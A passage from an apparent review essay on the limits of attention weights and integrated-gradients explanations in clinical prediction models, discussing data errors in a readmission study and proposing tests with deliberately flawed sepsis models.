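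A stronger argument for explanations is that they could expose a mistake in an individual patient's prediction. Validation shows how often a model is right across many patients, but the patient a doctor is treating may be unusual in a way the validation data did not cover. Ghassemi and colleagues object that current explanation methods cannot be relied on to expose such mistakes, and the experiment with biased models supports them. Nobody has yet shown that attention over vital signs can do so reliably.

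The same review cites Jain and Wallace's warning about attention weights, but then describes attention as providing "genuine interpretability" for a model of anesthesia depth because its weights fit what is known about brain waves. That agreement is encouraging, but it is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. Removing the highlighted brain waves from the input would better test whether the model used them.

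### Less ambitious uses

Developers can use attention weights to suggest where to look, without presenting them as the reason for a prediction. A second check can then confirm or reject the suggestion, and a misleading weight wastes only some time.

Finding data errors is the easiest use of explanations to defend, because someone can check the original record. Zhang and colleagues' data contain a likely example. Their patients' average body temperature was 68.9°F (about 20°C), while the median was 95.5°F, probably because many missing readings were entered as zeros. The average was 81.7°F for patients who returned to intensive care and 67.5°F for the others, so the zeros may help to predict readmission. Integrated gradients gave temperature 22% of the importance among the vital signs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to hidden infections, but the zeros could be responsible instead.

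A developer who followed up that 22% by looking at the raw temperatures would probably have noticed the problem, but so would anyone who read the table of averages. To justify using attention for this purpose, researchers should count how many confirmed errors it uncovers per hour of work and compare that rate with the rate from checking for impossible values. Checking attention will also miss errors in measurements that the model mostly ignores, even if those errors matter to other users of the data.

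Attention weights can also prompt developers to ask whether a model relies on when staff took measurements, as do the high weights on closely spaced blood pressure readings in Horn and colleagues' heatmap. Developers can check by replacing the measured values while keeping their times, then replacing the times while keeping the values. If the prediction responds mainly to the times, the model depends on staff behavior and may fail in a hospital with different habits. Developers should run this check even when the heatmap looks harmless, because a model can still use an input that has a low weight.

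Using attention weights to suggest medical hypotheses needs more evidence, because the hypotheses are about patients and not just the model. A study to test for causation is worth designing only if the pattern recurs in retrained versions of the model, in other hospitals and in other kinds of model.

Zhang and colleagues' account of early discharge shows why a high importance score is not enough to support an explanation. One of their inputs is the average length of stay in a unit minus the patient's own stay, so it is positive when the patient left early. This input received 20% of the importance among the continuous background variables, and they write that early discharge under pressure for beds raises the risk of return. In their table, however, patients who returned had stayed about 18 hours longer than their unit's average, while the others had stayed two hours less. This comparison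 does not adjust for other differences between the patients, so early discharge might still be harmful, but the importance score does not establish that.

Before deployment, reviewers could check heatmaps from many patients for signs of a flawed model, much as Kaji and colleagues did when they found that their models relied on doctors' reactions. A reviewer who can compare a hundred heatmaps without time pressure is more likely to spot a pattern than a doctor responding to one alarm, so the disappointing results with biased X-ray models may not apply to this kind of review.

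The best evidence that heatmaps help reviewers find flawed models would come from models with planted flaws. Researchers could train some sepsis models to depend on a treatment given after the diagnosis, or on the patient's ward, and train others without these flaws. One group of reviewers would get accuracy figures and patient records, and another would also get heatmaps. The heatmaps would be worth including if they helped reviewers find more of the flawed models without rejecting more of the sound ones. Reviewers would still need removal tests and accuracy figures for each patient group.
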